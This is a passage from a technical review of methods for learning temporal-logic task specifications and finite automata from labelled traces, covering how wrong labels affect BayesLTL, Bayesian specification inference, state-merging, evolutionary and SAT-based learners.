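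Some of these competing formulas are nearly the same rule, and others only look different. If a robot must pick up a block before placing it on a table, "A and B are eventually on the table" may agree with "the robot eventually holds A and B" on every trace in the sample. A user who wants the blocks on the table would notice the difference if the robot picked them up and kept holding them.

In *Learning Temporal Plan Preferences from Examples*, Seimetz, Eifler and Hoffmann (2021) measured how often a perfect fit recovers a hidden formula. They tested 1,284 pairs, each made up of a planning task and a hidden formula of size 2 to 10. For each pair, their program correctly labelled up to 50 plans, and an exact learner returned all the smallest formulas that fit the labels. They counted a pair as solved if one of these formulas was the hidden formula or was equivalent to it within the planning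 task.

When the planner generated plans without knowing the hidden formula, the learner solved many of the pairs with formulas of size 2 or 3, but fewer than a quarter of those with larger ones. The learner needs at least one positive and one negative example to start, and the best of four ways of generating plans produced both for only 659 of the 1,284 pairs. The learner did much better when the researchers used the hidden formula to generate equal numbers of good and bad plans. Seimetz and colleagues point out that the BayesLTL experiments generated examples in a similar way. A person who labels whatever a robot does will rarely get such a balanced sample, so BayesLTL would probably recover fewer rules in practice than in those experiments.

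Their definition of equivalence also allows for ambiguity that no amount of labelling can resolve. In one delivery task, the hidden formula was "package 1 is at some point in truck 1, or truck 1 is at some point at location 5", and the learner returned only the first half. The two formulas give the same result on every possible plan for that task, so labels from that task can't distinguish them, but they may give different results on a different road map.

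Returning many formulas at least shows the ambiguity and lets a person choose among them. Kim, in *Plan summarization for decision support in human team planning* (2020), developed a measure of how interesting people find a temporal formula, and it matched people's intuitions better than an existing measure. Kim's measure could help sort a list of 115 formulas, although an interesting formula isn't necessarily the right one.

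Grouping similar formulas would also shorten the list, but it requires a way to measure the distance between two formulas. Kim and colleagues called this an open research problem because the distance depends on which traces can occur, and Fahim and colleagues still listed distance measures as future work in 2026. When the source of traces is fixed, the share of traces on which two formulas disagree is a workable substitute.

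### When the right formula is not among the candidates

Kim and colleagues also applied BayesLTL to simulated air-combat exercises of the kind used to train pilots. An expert labeled 16 traces positive and eight negative, based on whether the mission had gained and kept air superiority. The traces had 15 propositions and averaged 11 steps. BayesLTL returned ten formulas within a second, each with an accuracy of 0.96, meaning that it contradicted one of the 24 labels.

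One of the formulas specifies that friendly losses always stay below 25% and that the strike aircraft is never shot at. Another specifies that losses stay below 25% until the aircraft release their weapons. The expert found the formulas consistent with the mission's objective.

Ten formulas each fit 23 of 24 labels, and the label they missed was correct. When the researchers discussed the results with the expert, they found that the rule that perfectly separated the two sets combined conjuncts from different templates. BayesLTL can't mix templates, so its search didn't include that rule.

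The household robot could run into the same problem. If its traces record only "water" and "goal", BayesLTL can express that the robot eventually reaches the goal, or that it never touches water before the goal, but not both. Any formula it returns will contradict some correct labels. The posterior does not show this, because the probabilities of the available formulas add up to one even if all of them are wrong.

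If BayesLTL's templates leave out the true formula, the formula it learns can contradict far more than one label in 24. Luo, Liang and colleagues, in *Bridging LTLf Inference to GNN Inference for Learning LTLf Formulae* (2022), tested BayesLTL on random formulas that did not have to follow its templates. They gave it 500 correctly labelled traces for each formula and two million samples, then measured its accuracy on 1,000 fresh traces, half of them positive, so guessing would score 50%. It averaged 85% for formulas with three operators and between 73% and 78% for those with six to fifteen. A user who blamed the contradictions on wrong labels could conclude that about a quarter of the labels were bad when all of them were correct.

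The obvious remedy is a larger set of candidate formulas. Ten of the 12 entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of temporal-logic learners search the full logic, but none of the 12 uses Bayesian inference. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) presents a later Bayesian model that combines three kinds of behaviour in one formula. On the air-combat exercises, the model's predictions matched an expert's more closely than those of standard supervised learning did.

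More candidates also mean more ways to fit a wrong label. With 15 propositions, letting BayesLTL mix its seven templates would raise the number of formulas from about 10⁶⁸ to about 10²²¹. If the misfit disappears in the larger set, the right formula may now be available, or the learner may have found an exception for a wrong label. A second person could help distinguish these cases by labeling the traces whose labels the smaller set's formula contradicted, without seeing the first labels. If the two people agree, that formula is probably wrong, unless both misread the rule in the same way.

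## Learning tasks from performances that people accept or reject

BayesLTL cannot combine different templates in one formula, so it could not infer the right rule in the air-combat exercises. A related model, Bayesian specification inference, combines three kinds of conjunct. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model for a robot that watches people do a task correctly. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (preprint 2021, journal article 2023) extended it to performances that a person has rejected.

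### A formula in three parts

Every formula in the model joins conjuncts of these kinds with "and":

| Part | Form | Example from setting a table |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G c | the person's wrists never come too close to the centrepiece |
| Eventually | a → F w | if the meal needs a bowl, the bowl ends up on the table |
| Order | a → (¬w₂ U w₁) | the bowl does not go down before the dinner plate |

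Here c is a condition, w, w₁ and w₂ are subtasks, and a is a fact fixed before the performance starts, such as what is on the menu. The user lists the possible conditions and subtasks, and the learner infers which belong in the formula. It could learn the household robot's rule, (¬water) U goal, if the user listed "goal" and "water" as subtasks.

The prior includes each possible condition and subtask with probability 0.8, so adding one makes a formula four times as probable before the learner sees any labels. In BayesLTL's prior, each added conjunct makes a formula less probable.

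The user picks one of three priors for the order of the subtasks. Prior 1 puts all subtasks in a single sequence, with every sequence equally likely. Prior 2 shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3, and only subtasks in the same piece have to follow that order. With two subtasks, this gives "either order" a probability of 0.3 and each fixed order 0.35. Prior 3 arranges the subtasks in trees, where each subtask must come before everything below it.

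None of these priors can express the rule that the bowl must go down after both the plate and the napkin, which may go down in either order. A subtask in a tree has only one immediate predecessor, so a tree that puts the bowl after both must also fix the order of the plate and the napkin. The rule therefore has a prior probability of zero, which no number of labels can raise.

### What a label does to the posterior

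Suppose a formula has N conjuncts and a coin toss decides whether a performance satisfies each one. The performance then satisfies the whole formula with probability 1/2ᴺ. If people keep accepting performances that satisfy a demanding formula, this is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the likelihood favours demanding formulas:

| Label | Performance satisfies the formula | Performance violates the formula |
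|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2ᴺ | ε |
| Rejected | ε | 2ᴺ ÷ (2ᴺ − 1) |

These weights can exceed one because only the ratios between formulas matter. The learner multiplies a formula's prior probability by one weight per performance and estimates the posterior with the same kind of sampler that BayesLTL uses.

Each extra conjunct in a formula doubles the weight the formula gets from every accepted performance that satisfies it. This is the *size principle*, and a learner that sees only accepted performances needs something like it, because a formula that allows everything would fit them all. Rejections provide little information about a formula's length. A formula that correctly excludes a rejected performance gets a weight of 2 if it has one conjunct and 1.03 if it has five.

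The constant ε sets the penalty for a misfit. The stated aim is for one misfit to cancel four fits, but the printed expression for ε gives a number above one, which would reward misfits in a small problem. The expression makes sense if it is read as the negative logarithm of ε. Then ε = 2^(−4M), where M is the number of conjuncts in a formula that includes every condition, every subtask and an order for every pair of subtasks. The calculations below use this reading. Because ε is above zero, one wrong label cannot rule out the ground truth, and other labels can outweigh the wrong one.

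### One wrong rejection

Suppose a robot must place a plate and a bowl, in either order. The learner already knows that both must be placed, so it has three candidates: "either order", which has two conjuncts, and "plate first" and "bowl first", which have three each. M is 3, so ε is 1/4,096.

People accept three performances with the plate first and one with the bowl first. Then someone wrongly rejects another bowl-first performance. With Prior 2, the weights are:

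- either order: 0.3 × 4⁴ × 1/4,096 = 0.019
- plate first: 0.35 × 8³ × 1/4,096 × 8/7 = 0.050

"Bowl first" contradicts four labels, so its weight is negligible. Dividing by the total gives "plate first" a probability of 73%. Other samples give different results:

| Plate first, accepted | Bowl first, accepted | Bowl first, wrongly rejected | Probability of "either order" | Probability of "plate first" |
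|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 99.94% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.002% | 99.998% |

One more accepted bowl-first performance is enough to outweigh the wrong rejection. But each plate-first performance, though correctly accepted, doubles the odds in favour of the false rule, "plate first". After 20 of these, two accepted bowl-first performances no longer outweigh one wrong rejection, and "plate first" is 21 times as probable as the true rule. A third accepted bowl-first performance would settle it in favour of the true rule.

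### One wrong acceptance

A wrong acceptance can be much harder for correct labels to outweigh. The table-setting task below has one condition, eight subtasks and 28 pairs of subtasks, so M is 37, and its true formula has 12 conjuncts. If someone accepts a performance in which a wrist comes too close to the centrepiece, the true formula gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁴⁸ for that performance, while the same formula without the centrepiece rule gets 2¹¹.

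The true formula is now behind by a factor of 2¹⁵⁹. The prior recovers a factor of four and each correct acceptance recovers a factor of two, so catching up takes 157 correct acceptances. One correct rejection of the same fault recovers a factor of 2¹⁴⁸, after which nine correct acceptances are enough. Anyone who expects a few wrong acceptances should therefore also collect rejected performances, especially ones that break only one rule.

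### Waypoints and dinner tables

The first experiments used simulated agents that had to avoid threats and visit four or five waypoints. A program generated the performances from a known formula, so all of them were acceptable. The researchers measured the *similarity* of two formulas as the number of conjuncts they share divided by the number of distinct conjuncts that appear in either.

When three of the five waypoints had a fixed order, ten performances were enough to rank the ground-truth formula among the five most probable. When the order didn't matter, ten performances were enough to rank it first. When all four waypoints had a fixed order, Prior 2 recovered the exact formula from larger samples, but Prior 3 had not recovered it after 30 performances. The researchers also tried a likelihood without the size principle, similar to BayesLTL's, and it favoured simple formulas that left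 out much of the task.

Prior 3 tended to add unnecessary orders. With the published settings for five subtasks, it gives a 21% probability to having no order at all, compared with 0.8% for Prior 2. These settings suggest the opposite of a bias towards long chains, which is the paper's explanation, so the unnecessary orders must have another cause.

For the table-setting task, six people gave 71 demonstrations with eight pieces of tableware. The dinner plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. With Prior 2, the ground truth was among the five most probable formulas at every sample size. With Prior 3 and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon, although the spoon went down first in four of the demonstrations.

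This result is hard to reconcile with the stated penalty. The false rule gains 67 doublings from the demonstrations that follow it, but it should lose 640 from the four that don't. If the program used the printed value of ε, about 103, directly, the false rule would lose only about 21 and would win. The sampler, which drew 10,000 formulas, may also have missed the better one.

The model's formulas reached a similarity of more than 90% in both experiments, but a formula with that score can still omit an important rule. A table-setting formula that leaves out one of the 12 true conjuncts scores 92%, whether the missing conjunct concerns a spoon or is the only safety condition.

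When people repeat the same demonstration, the learner is more likely to infer an order that the task doesn't require. Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023), in *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, used the same model and noted that non-experts may not naturally vary their demonstrations. Their program therefore rearranged the workspace so that the shortest route visited the goals in a new order. In a study with 20 people, four tasks and 600 demonstrations, this method always reached a low error within ten demonstrations.

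### Missions judged by an expert

The air-combat experiment used 24 simulated missions. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each mission had achieved three objectives: air superiority, destruction of the target on time, and friendly losses of no more than 25%. The researchers trained the model on 18 missions and had it predict the expert's verdicts on the other six, repeating this until every mission had been in a test set.

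They scored the predictions with a weighted F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases for both verdicts and equals 1 for perfect predictions:

| Learner | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Limited losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural networks | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian specification inference, Prior 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The preprint of *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* compared the model only with the recurrent networks, which had learned to predict the more common verdict. The journal version added a transformer, which outperformed the model on two of the three objectives. The model's advantage over ordinary supervised learning is therefore much weaker than the preprint suggested. The model was clearly better when the researchers trained both on successful missions alone. The transformer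 then classified every failed mission as a success, while the model correctly classified 63% to 100% of the failures, depending on the objective.

The formula for limited losses shows a drawback of the size principle. The vocabulary included a proposition for losses below 25%, so one conjunct could state the objective. The model's most probable formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and friendly forces to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. These events often accompanied success, but the objective doesn't require them. With all 24 missions as training data, this formula scored 0.959, so it contradicted at least one label. If the expert applied the objective as written, the one-conjunct formula would have contradicted none.

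None of these experiments tested wrong labels. A program guaranteed that the waypoint performances were acceptable, the researchers assumed that the table-setting demonstrations were too, and nobody checked the commander's verdicts against a second expert's. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) extends the model so that the robot asks for a verdict on the performance it is least sure about, but the researchers assumed that the teacher's answers are perfect. For 16 of the 27 people in their study, the most probable formula after two demonstrations and three answers was the ground truth.

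### Acting when several formulas remain probable

If the posterior remains spread over several formulas, the robot still has to act. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, compared several ways to choose its behaviour:

- *Most likely* satisfies the single most probable formula and ignores the rest.
- *Maximum coverage* satisfies as many of the formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
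- *Minimum regret* satisfies formulas with the greatest total probability, which minimises the probability of breaking the true rule.
- *Chance constrained* considers only the most probable formulas, taking just enough of them to reach a total probability chosen by the user, and applies minimum regret to those.

The choices often agree, but they can differ sharply when the most probable formula is lenient or when formulas conflict. Each percentage below is the probability of breaking the true rule. The middle row is an example from Shah and colleagues, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

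| Formulas and their probabilities | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach the goal (0.5); stay dry until the goal (0.3); reach the goal and never touch water (0.2) | may wade, up to 50% | stays dry, 0% | stays dry, 0% |
| visit A but not C (0.05); visit B but not C (0.15); visit C (0.8) | visits C, 20% | visits A and B, 80% | visits C, 20% |
| stay out of the kitchen (0.4); go to the sink in the kitchen (0.3); go to the stove in the kitchen (0.3) | stays out, 60% | visits both, 40% | visits both, 40% |

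Maximum coverage makes sense if each formula comes from a different person and everyone's wishes count equally. It is less suited to a posterior over one person's intention, because it can favor satisfying two unlikely formulas over one likely formula. Minimum regret uses the probabilities but treats every violation as equally bad. If one rule prevents injuries and another concerns the cutlery, the user would have to give the safety rule extra weight.

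To plan for several formulas at once, the robot tracks how far it has progressed with each one. Shah and colleagues combine the formulas' automata into one machine, then use reinforcement learning to find behaviour with the highest expected reward. They tested this on the table-setting task with a posterior from 30 demonstrations. The posterior contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable.

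| Choice | Formulas considered | States in the combined machine | Runs that broke a rule, out of 20,000 | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, at least 70% | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, at least 90% | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true order rules, so about half of the simulated runs broke that rule. On a physical robot, 8 of 20 runs broke it, while the other choices produced no violations. Considering just three formulas prevented nearly all the violations even though the true formula was not among them, presumably because the three together imposed the missing order. But caution made the robot less flexible. Under minimum regret, it used fewer than a third of the 6,720 valid ways to order the eight pieces.

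Minimum regret can also limit the harm from some wrong labels. In the plate-and-bowl example, the wrong rejection left "plate first" at 73% and "either order" at 27%. A robot that places the plate first satisfies both formulas, so the mistake limits its choice of order but doesn't make it break the true rule.

It offers no such protection after the wrong acceptance in the table-setting example. Without rejections or many more correct acceptances, the formula with the centrepiece rule is so improbable that 10,000 samples would almost certainly not include it. The planner receives only the formulas that the sampler found, so it would have no rule for keeping the robot away from the centrepiece.

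## Finding automata from mislabelled strings

BayesLTL and Bayesian specification inference can return only the kinds of formula their priors allow. A search for a DFA has no such restriction, because every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA. Automata researchers call a trace a *string* and each step a *letter*, so the letters are the possible combinations of true propositions.

The usual reference point for wrong labels is a contest at GECCO 2004, a conference on evolutionary computation. Contestants had to recover a DFA from labelled strings after the organisers flipped 10% of the labels at random. Lucas (2004), in *GECCO 2004 Competition Results*, names Jonatan Gomez as the winner.

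Finding a small automaton that fits the labels is hard even when every label is correct. Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether any DFA with at most a given number of states fits a sample is NP-complete. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) reports that it is also hard to guarantee a DFA whose size is at most some fixed power of the smallest one's, whatever the power. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete even when all the labelled strings are prefixes of one string. Learners therefore either search exhaustively for small automata or accept a good one that may not be the smallest.

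### Merging states in a prefix tree

State merging looks for a good automaton, not necessarily the best one. It starts from a *prefix tree*, an automaton with one state for each beginning of a string in the sample. Strings that begin the same way share the first part of their path, and each label is attached to the state where its string ends. The tree fits every label but doesn't classify most strings outside the sample.

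The learner generalises by merging states. If two merged states both have a transition on the same letter, the states those transitions lead to must merge as well, and so on down the tree. If this would merge an accepting state with a rejecting one, the learner cancels the whole merge.

The order of the merges matters because the learner never undoes one. *Results of the Abbadingo one DFA learning competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) describes Price's winning rule, *evidence-driven state merging* (EDSM), under which the learner makes the merge with the most evidence in its favour. *Adapting the EDSM Algorithm for Ensemble Learning* (Dumitru, 2025) sets out a version in which a merge scores one point for each pair of states it combines that have the same label. The learner keeps a core of settled states, at first only the start state, and tries to merge their neighbours into it.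 A neighbour that cannot merge with any settled state becomes settled itself.

For the household robot, let d stand for a dry step away from the goal, w for a wet step away from the goal, and g for a step at the goal. Suppose the sample accepts g and dg and rejects d, wg and dwg, all correctly. The prefix tree has eight states, and the learner first considers merging the start with one of its three neighbours:

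| State to merge with the start | All labels correct | wg wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| d | allowed, score 2 | cancelled, because wg and dwg disagree |
| w | cancelled, because g and wg disagree | allowed, score 1 |
| g | allowed, score 0 | allowed, score 0 |

With correct labels, the learner merges the start with d, which is right because the robot is still travelling after a dry step. The wrong label leads the learner to merge the start with w instead, so it treats a robot that has waded as one that has not moved. It must then keep d separate from the start, because merging them would put the rejected string dwg in the same state as g. The resulting automaton ignores water before the first dry step but rejects runs that enter water after it.

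Larger samples make blocked merges more likely. At an error rate of 10%, two labels that should agree differ 18% of the time. A correct merge that compares ten separate pairs of labels has a 14% chance (0.82¹⁰) of not being blocked, and one that compares twenty pairs has a 2% chance. EDSM relies on the merges with the most evidence, which wrong labels are most likely to block. *A More Bio-plausible Approach to the Evolutionary Inference of Finite State Machines* (Shayani and Bentley, 2007) reports that the performance of such methods falls dramatically on noisy samples.

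### Labels by majority vote

Lucas and Reynolds (2005), in *Learning deterministic finite automata with a smart state labeling evolutionary algorithm*, search only for the automaton's transitions, without using a prefix tree. To decide which states accept, their program runs every string through the automaton and gives each state the majority label of the strings that end there.

For fixed transitions, no choice of accepting states contradicts fewer labels than the one picked by the vote, so the program can search over transitions alone. With ten states and two letters, there are 10²⁰ possible sets of transitions, and for each one the vote immediately picks the best of 1,024 possible sets of accepting states.

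Suppose the program has found the correct transitions for the robot, and the sample has 30 strings, three of them mislabelled:

| State | Positive labels | Negative labels | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| travelling | 1 | 8 | reject |
| arrived | 11 | 1 | accept |
| failed | 1 | 8 | reject |

All three states get the right label, and the automaton contradicts only the labels of the three mislabelled strings. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a majority of nine labels is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three labels and 10% for one. Voting therefore helps only in states where several strings end. It can also handle opposite labels on the same string, because both count as votes in the same state. A prefix tree cannot store both labels, because one state would have to both accept and reject.

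The vote also helps the program identify good transitions. Nine strings ended in "failed", all with negative labels, and six of them go on to reach the goal. Suppose a rival automaton ignores water. Those six strings would then end in "arrived", which would have 11 positive and 7 negative labels, and the other three would end in "travelling", which would have 2 positive and 10 negative. The rival would contradict nine labels, while the correct transitions contradict three.

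*Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) describes a program that searches for an automaton that fits the labels. If the user believes that the target has n states, the program uses 5n/4. It starts from random transitions and makes random changes, keeping each one unless it lowers the share of labels that the automaton matches. After 10,000 attempts without improvement, it restarts from new random transitions. It stops after a million changes, or earlier if an automaton fits every label, and returns the best automaton it has found. With many wrong labels and few states, a perfect fit is unlikely, so the program will usually make all million changes. The cap on states matters because, with enough states, the program could fit the wrong labels by giving each mislabelled string a state of its own.

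Lucas and Reynolds found that, on noisy samples, their method consistently outperformed EDSM and the other significant methods from two recent contests. Ulyantsev and colleagues add that the method could identify the target DFA within a limited time even with 10% of the labels flipped, and that it clearly beat every entry in the GECCO contest. The result against EDSM is unsurprising, because EDSM has to fit the wrong labels. The result against the contest entries is more informative, though Lucas and Reynolds made that comparison after the contest, which Lucas had helped to run.

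The winning entry had borrowed their voting rule. Gomez's *An Incremental Learning Algorithm for Deterministic Finite Automata using Evolutionary Algorithms* describes a program that evolves the transitions of 20 automata, each starting with 10 to 50 states. The program sorts the strings by length, divides them into 40 groups and begins with the shortest. Once an automaton classifies 80% of these correctly, or after 500 generations, the program adds the next group. The target in the final stage is 100%. With a tenth of the labels wrong, an automaton that reached 100% would have learned the mistakes too, so the 80% target suits the contest better.

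Both programs are likely to have more trouble when the ground truth accepts very few strings. Bongard and Lipson mention a standard test language that accepts only 2.4% of random strings. If 10% of labels are flipped, 11.9% of the labels are positive, and more than four fifths of those are wrong. A one-state automaton that rejects everything then contradicts 11.9% of the labels, while the ground truth contradicts 10%. A search that starts from random transitions will find the one-state automaton immediately and may never improve on it. Shayani and Bentley also note that evolutionary methods scale poorly as the target automaton grows.

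### A SAT solver that can flip labels

An evolutionary search may fail to find a suitable automaton even when one exists. Ulyantsev and colleagues built a learner that can prove when none exists. Like Neider and Gavran's exact learner for formulas, it uses a SAT solver and tries sizes in increasing order.

The solver must assign each state of the prefix tree to one of the C states of the unknown DFA. Its variables record this assignment, where each letter leads from each DFA state, and which DFA states accept. If the solver assigns a tree state to DFA state 2 and that tree state's child on letter d to DFA state 3, then d must lead from 2 to 3. When the labels are correct, a DFA state must also accept if it contains a positively labelled tree state and reject if it contains a negatively labelled one.

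To allow for wrong labels, Ulyantsev and colleagues give each labelled tree state a *flip variable*. The label is binding only if its flip variable is false. At most K flip variables may be true, because otherwise the solver could ignore all the labels and return a one-state automaton. The encoding lists the flipped states in K numbered slots, in increasing order, so that the solver doesn't consider the same set of flips several times.

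The solver could also repeat work by checking automata that differ only in how their states are numbered. The start is always state 1, but the other six states of a seven-state DFA can be numbered in 720 ways. The learner therefore permits only one numbering. It follows the transitions out of state 1 in alphabetical order of their letters and gives each new state the next number, then does the same from state 2 and so on. In the robot's automaton, d leads from the start back to itself, g leads to "arrived" and w to "failed", so "arrived" must be 2 and "failed" must be 3.

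An earlier method for removing duplicates looked for tree states that could not be merged because of their labels, and assigned each to a different DFA state in advance. This does not work when labels may be wrong, because no pair of labels can rule out a merge for certain.

The ground-truth automata in the experiments had a two-letter alphabet and five to ten states, and the samples had 10, 25 or 50 strings per state. Lucas and Reynolds's method was clearly better at error rates above 4%, so Ulyantsev and colleagues ran the full comparison only between 1% and 4%. In that range, the SAT learner was faster only when the automaton had fewer than seven states and the sample had fewer than 50 strings per state, and the difference was small. The comparison excluded every sample that the learners did not solve within 1,800 seconds.

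To test proofs of non-existence, they generated strings from a DFA with one more state than the solver could use:

| States allowed | Error rate | Average time with fixed numbering | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 12 s | 257 s |
| 5 | 2% | 46 s | 1,297 s |
| 6 | 1% | 110 s | timed out |
| 6 | 2% | 582 s | timed out |
| 7 | 1% | 995 s | timed out |
| 7 | 2% | timed out | timed out |

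At seven states and 2%, the sample has 350 strings and seven of the labels may be wrong. There are about 120 trillion ways to choose those seven. At the contest's 10%, there would be 35 wrong labels and about 10⁴⁸ ways to choose them. The solver doesn't check these one at a time, but a proof has to exclude them all. Faster computers and solvers than those of 2016 would raise the limit, though probably not to 10%.

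Where a proof is feasible, it can establish the smallest DFA size for a given limit on contradicted labels, which evolutionary search cannot. For example, if every six-state DFA contradicts more than three labels but some seven-state DFA contradicts three or fewer, then seven states is the minimum for a limit of three. The true DFA could still have six states if the sample contains a fourth wrong label, because it would contradict that label too.

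Ulyantsev and colleagues also used the solver to measure ambiguity. Each time it finds an automaton, the learner adds a constraint that excludes it and asks for another. They applied this to samples with correct labels and counted how many of 100 samples had more than one smallest DFA:

| States in the ground truth | 5 strings per state | 10 strings per state | 25 strings per state |
|---|---|---|---|
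| 5 | 79 | 31 | 14 |
| 8 | 91 | 36 | 11 |
| 12 | 100 | 52 | 8 |

These counts exclude variants that differ only in transitions that no string in the sample uses. Allowing flipped labels can add candidates of the same size but never removes any, because an automaton that fits every label still qualifies. Someone who labels 60 strings for a 12-state rule should therefore expect several answers, even if every label is correct.

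### A limit on flips or a price for each one

A limit of K flips suits the GECCO contest, where the organisers announced how many labels they had changed. People who label traces rarely know how many mistakes they have made. An alternative is to charge a price for each contradicted label and each state, as BayesLTL does for labels and conjuncts, and look for the lowest total. Suppose a sample has 200 strings with 20 wrong labels, and the ground truth has four states:

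| States | Fewest labels contradicted | Total if a state costs as much as two flips | Total if a state costs as much as one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 37 | 34 |
| 4 | 20 | 28 | 24 |
| 5 | 19 | 29 | 24 |
| 6 | 17 | 29 | 23 |

The SAT learner stops at four states for any K from 20 to 30, but it continues to six when K = 18 and stops at three when K = 31. A penalty of two flips per state selects four states without any information about the number of errors, but a penalty of one flip per state selects six.

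Bayes' rule suggests how large the penalty for an extra state should be. There are roughly n²ⁿ × 2ⁿ ÷ (n − 1)! different automata with n states and two letters, which is about 175,000 for four states and 13 million for five. If both sizes are equally probable at the start, and so are all automata of the same size, a particular five-state automaton is initially about 75 times less probable than a particular four-state one. At an error rate of 10%, each contradiction the larger automaton avoids makes it nine times more probable, so it has to avoid two to become the more probable of the two. At 1% the factor is 99, so avoiding one is enough. The user still has to estimate the error rate, but a small mistake changes the penalty only slightly, whereas a limit set slightly too low excludes the ground truth.

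The advantage of limiting the number of flipped labels is that the search has a yes-or-no answer, and a "no" proves that no automaton of the given size fits within the limit. If flips are penalised instead, there is always a best automaton, however badly it fits. Ulyantsev and colleagues planned a MaxSAT version with labels as soft constraints, which could minimise the number of flips at each size and so fill in the second column of the table directly.

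### Merging with a statistical test

State merging is much faster than a SAT search, and researchers have tried to keep that speed without requiring a perfect fit. *On State Merging in Grammatical Inference* (Sebban and Janodet, 2003) uses a statistical test that compares proportions of labels, instead of rejecting a merge because of one conflict. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) presents a Python library in which users can define such merging rules in a few lines. One of its examples rejects merges using a binomial test based on an estimate of the error rate.

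A test of this kind asks how surprising the minority labels in a merged state would be if all of them were mistakes. With an error rate of 10%, and rejecting a merge if the chance of so many mistakes is below 5%, the limits are:

| Labels in the merged state | Largest minority allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 15 |

Any split of two or four labels passes, so the test can detect a difference only in states with more labels. In the five-string robot example, it would allow the correct merge of the start with d despite the wrong label, but it would also allow the false merge with w, whatever the labels were. In a prefix tree, states far from the start often have one label or none. A merge can also involve many tests. If each of 20 independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of correct merges would fail, so the user would need a stricter test for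 each state and even more labels to detect real differences.

People can sometimes supply better information than a single error rate. *Boosting Grammatical Inference with Confidence Oracles* (Janodet, Nock and colleagues, 2004) proposes combining many merged automata and weighting the examples by how confident an oracle is in each label. A human labeller could act as the oracle by saying which labels were doubtful. This would help with borderline cases but not with a misread rule, which people apply with full confidence.

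### Automaton learning in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on automata still assumes correct labels. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) uses a reinforcement learning method but defines the task as finding a smallest DFA that agrees with every label. Dumitru combined ten EDSM automata by weighted vote and improved the results on sparse samples. Voting may not help much with wrong labels, because each EDSM automaton agrees with all its training labels, and a mislabelled string in all ten training sets will lead all ten to the same mistake. *DeepDFA*, a neural method covered in the next section, is an exception to the assumption of correct labels and reports similar results with 1% of labels wrong and with none.

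There has been more progress in theory. In *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, Cheng (2026) proved that almost all automata with random transitions and two letters can be learned in polynomial time from random strings of a fixed length. Learning an automaton here means predicting the labels of new strings accurately. The result is consistent with the apparent difficulty of learning parity with noise, because that problem involves specially constructed automata and labels with errors.

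Cheng assumes correct labels, but the method could probably tolerate random errors at a known rate η. It relies on averages over many labels, counting acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, and random errors only shrink each average by a factor of 1 − 2η. The sample size is a much greater obstacle. In one version of the method, when the string length equals the number of states n, the bound on the number of strings in the first batch grows as n^573,722. Cheng's experiments suggest that shorter calculations would often be accurate enough, but they do not yet provide a practical learner.

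The older results therefore remain the main evidence about error rates near 10%. Evolutionary search can recover small automata at that rate. Exhaustive search can prove that no such automaton exists, but only when errors are much rarer.

Even these results may not carry over to temporal specifications. Gomez, Cheng, and Ulyantsev and colleagues all used two-letter alphabets, which are equivalent to traces with a single proposition. Ten propositions give 1,024 letters, so a ten-state DFA has 10,240 transitions. A sample of 500 ten-step traces contains 5,000 steps, so more than half of those transitions never appear in it. A temporal formula that mentions only "water" and "goal" ignores the other eight propositions, but a learner that treats each combination of propositions as a separate letter has to learn from the sample that those eight don't matter.

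## Learners for large samples

Constraint solvers often run out of time on large formulas, even when every label is correct. Luo and colleagues gave the MaxSAT tree learner 500 correctly labelled traces and one hour for each hidden formula. It solved 49 of 50 samples when the formula had three operators, but only 5 of 50 when it had twelve. The formulas it found classified new traces with 100% accuracy. The learner failed when they flipped some of the labels.

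Neider and Roy point out that almost all constraint-based learners could allow some misclassified examples, as the MaxSAT learner does, if their solvers support it. This would help them tolerate wrong labels but wouldn't make them faster. Fahim and colleagues still used such a solver in 2026.

Other learners avoid constraint solvers. Some build formulas piece by piece from events in the traces, and some train a neural network and then convert it into a formula or an automaton.

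### Formulas built from sequences of events

SCARLET comes from *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021). It starts with *directed formulas*, which describe events in a fixed order, with either an exact or a minimum gap between them. For example, F(goal ∧ X water) means that the robot is at the goal at some step and in water at the next. F(goal ∧ F X water) means that the robot is at the goal at some step and in water at some later step.

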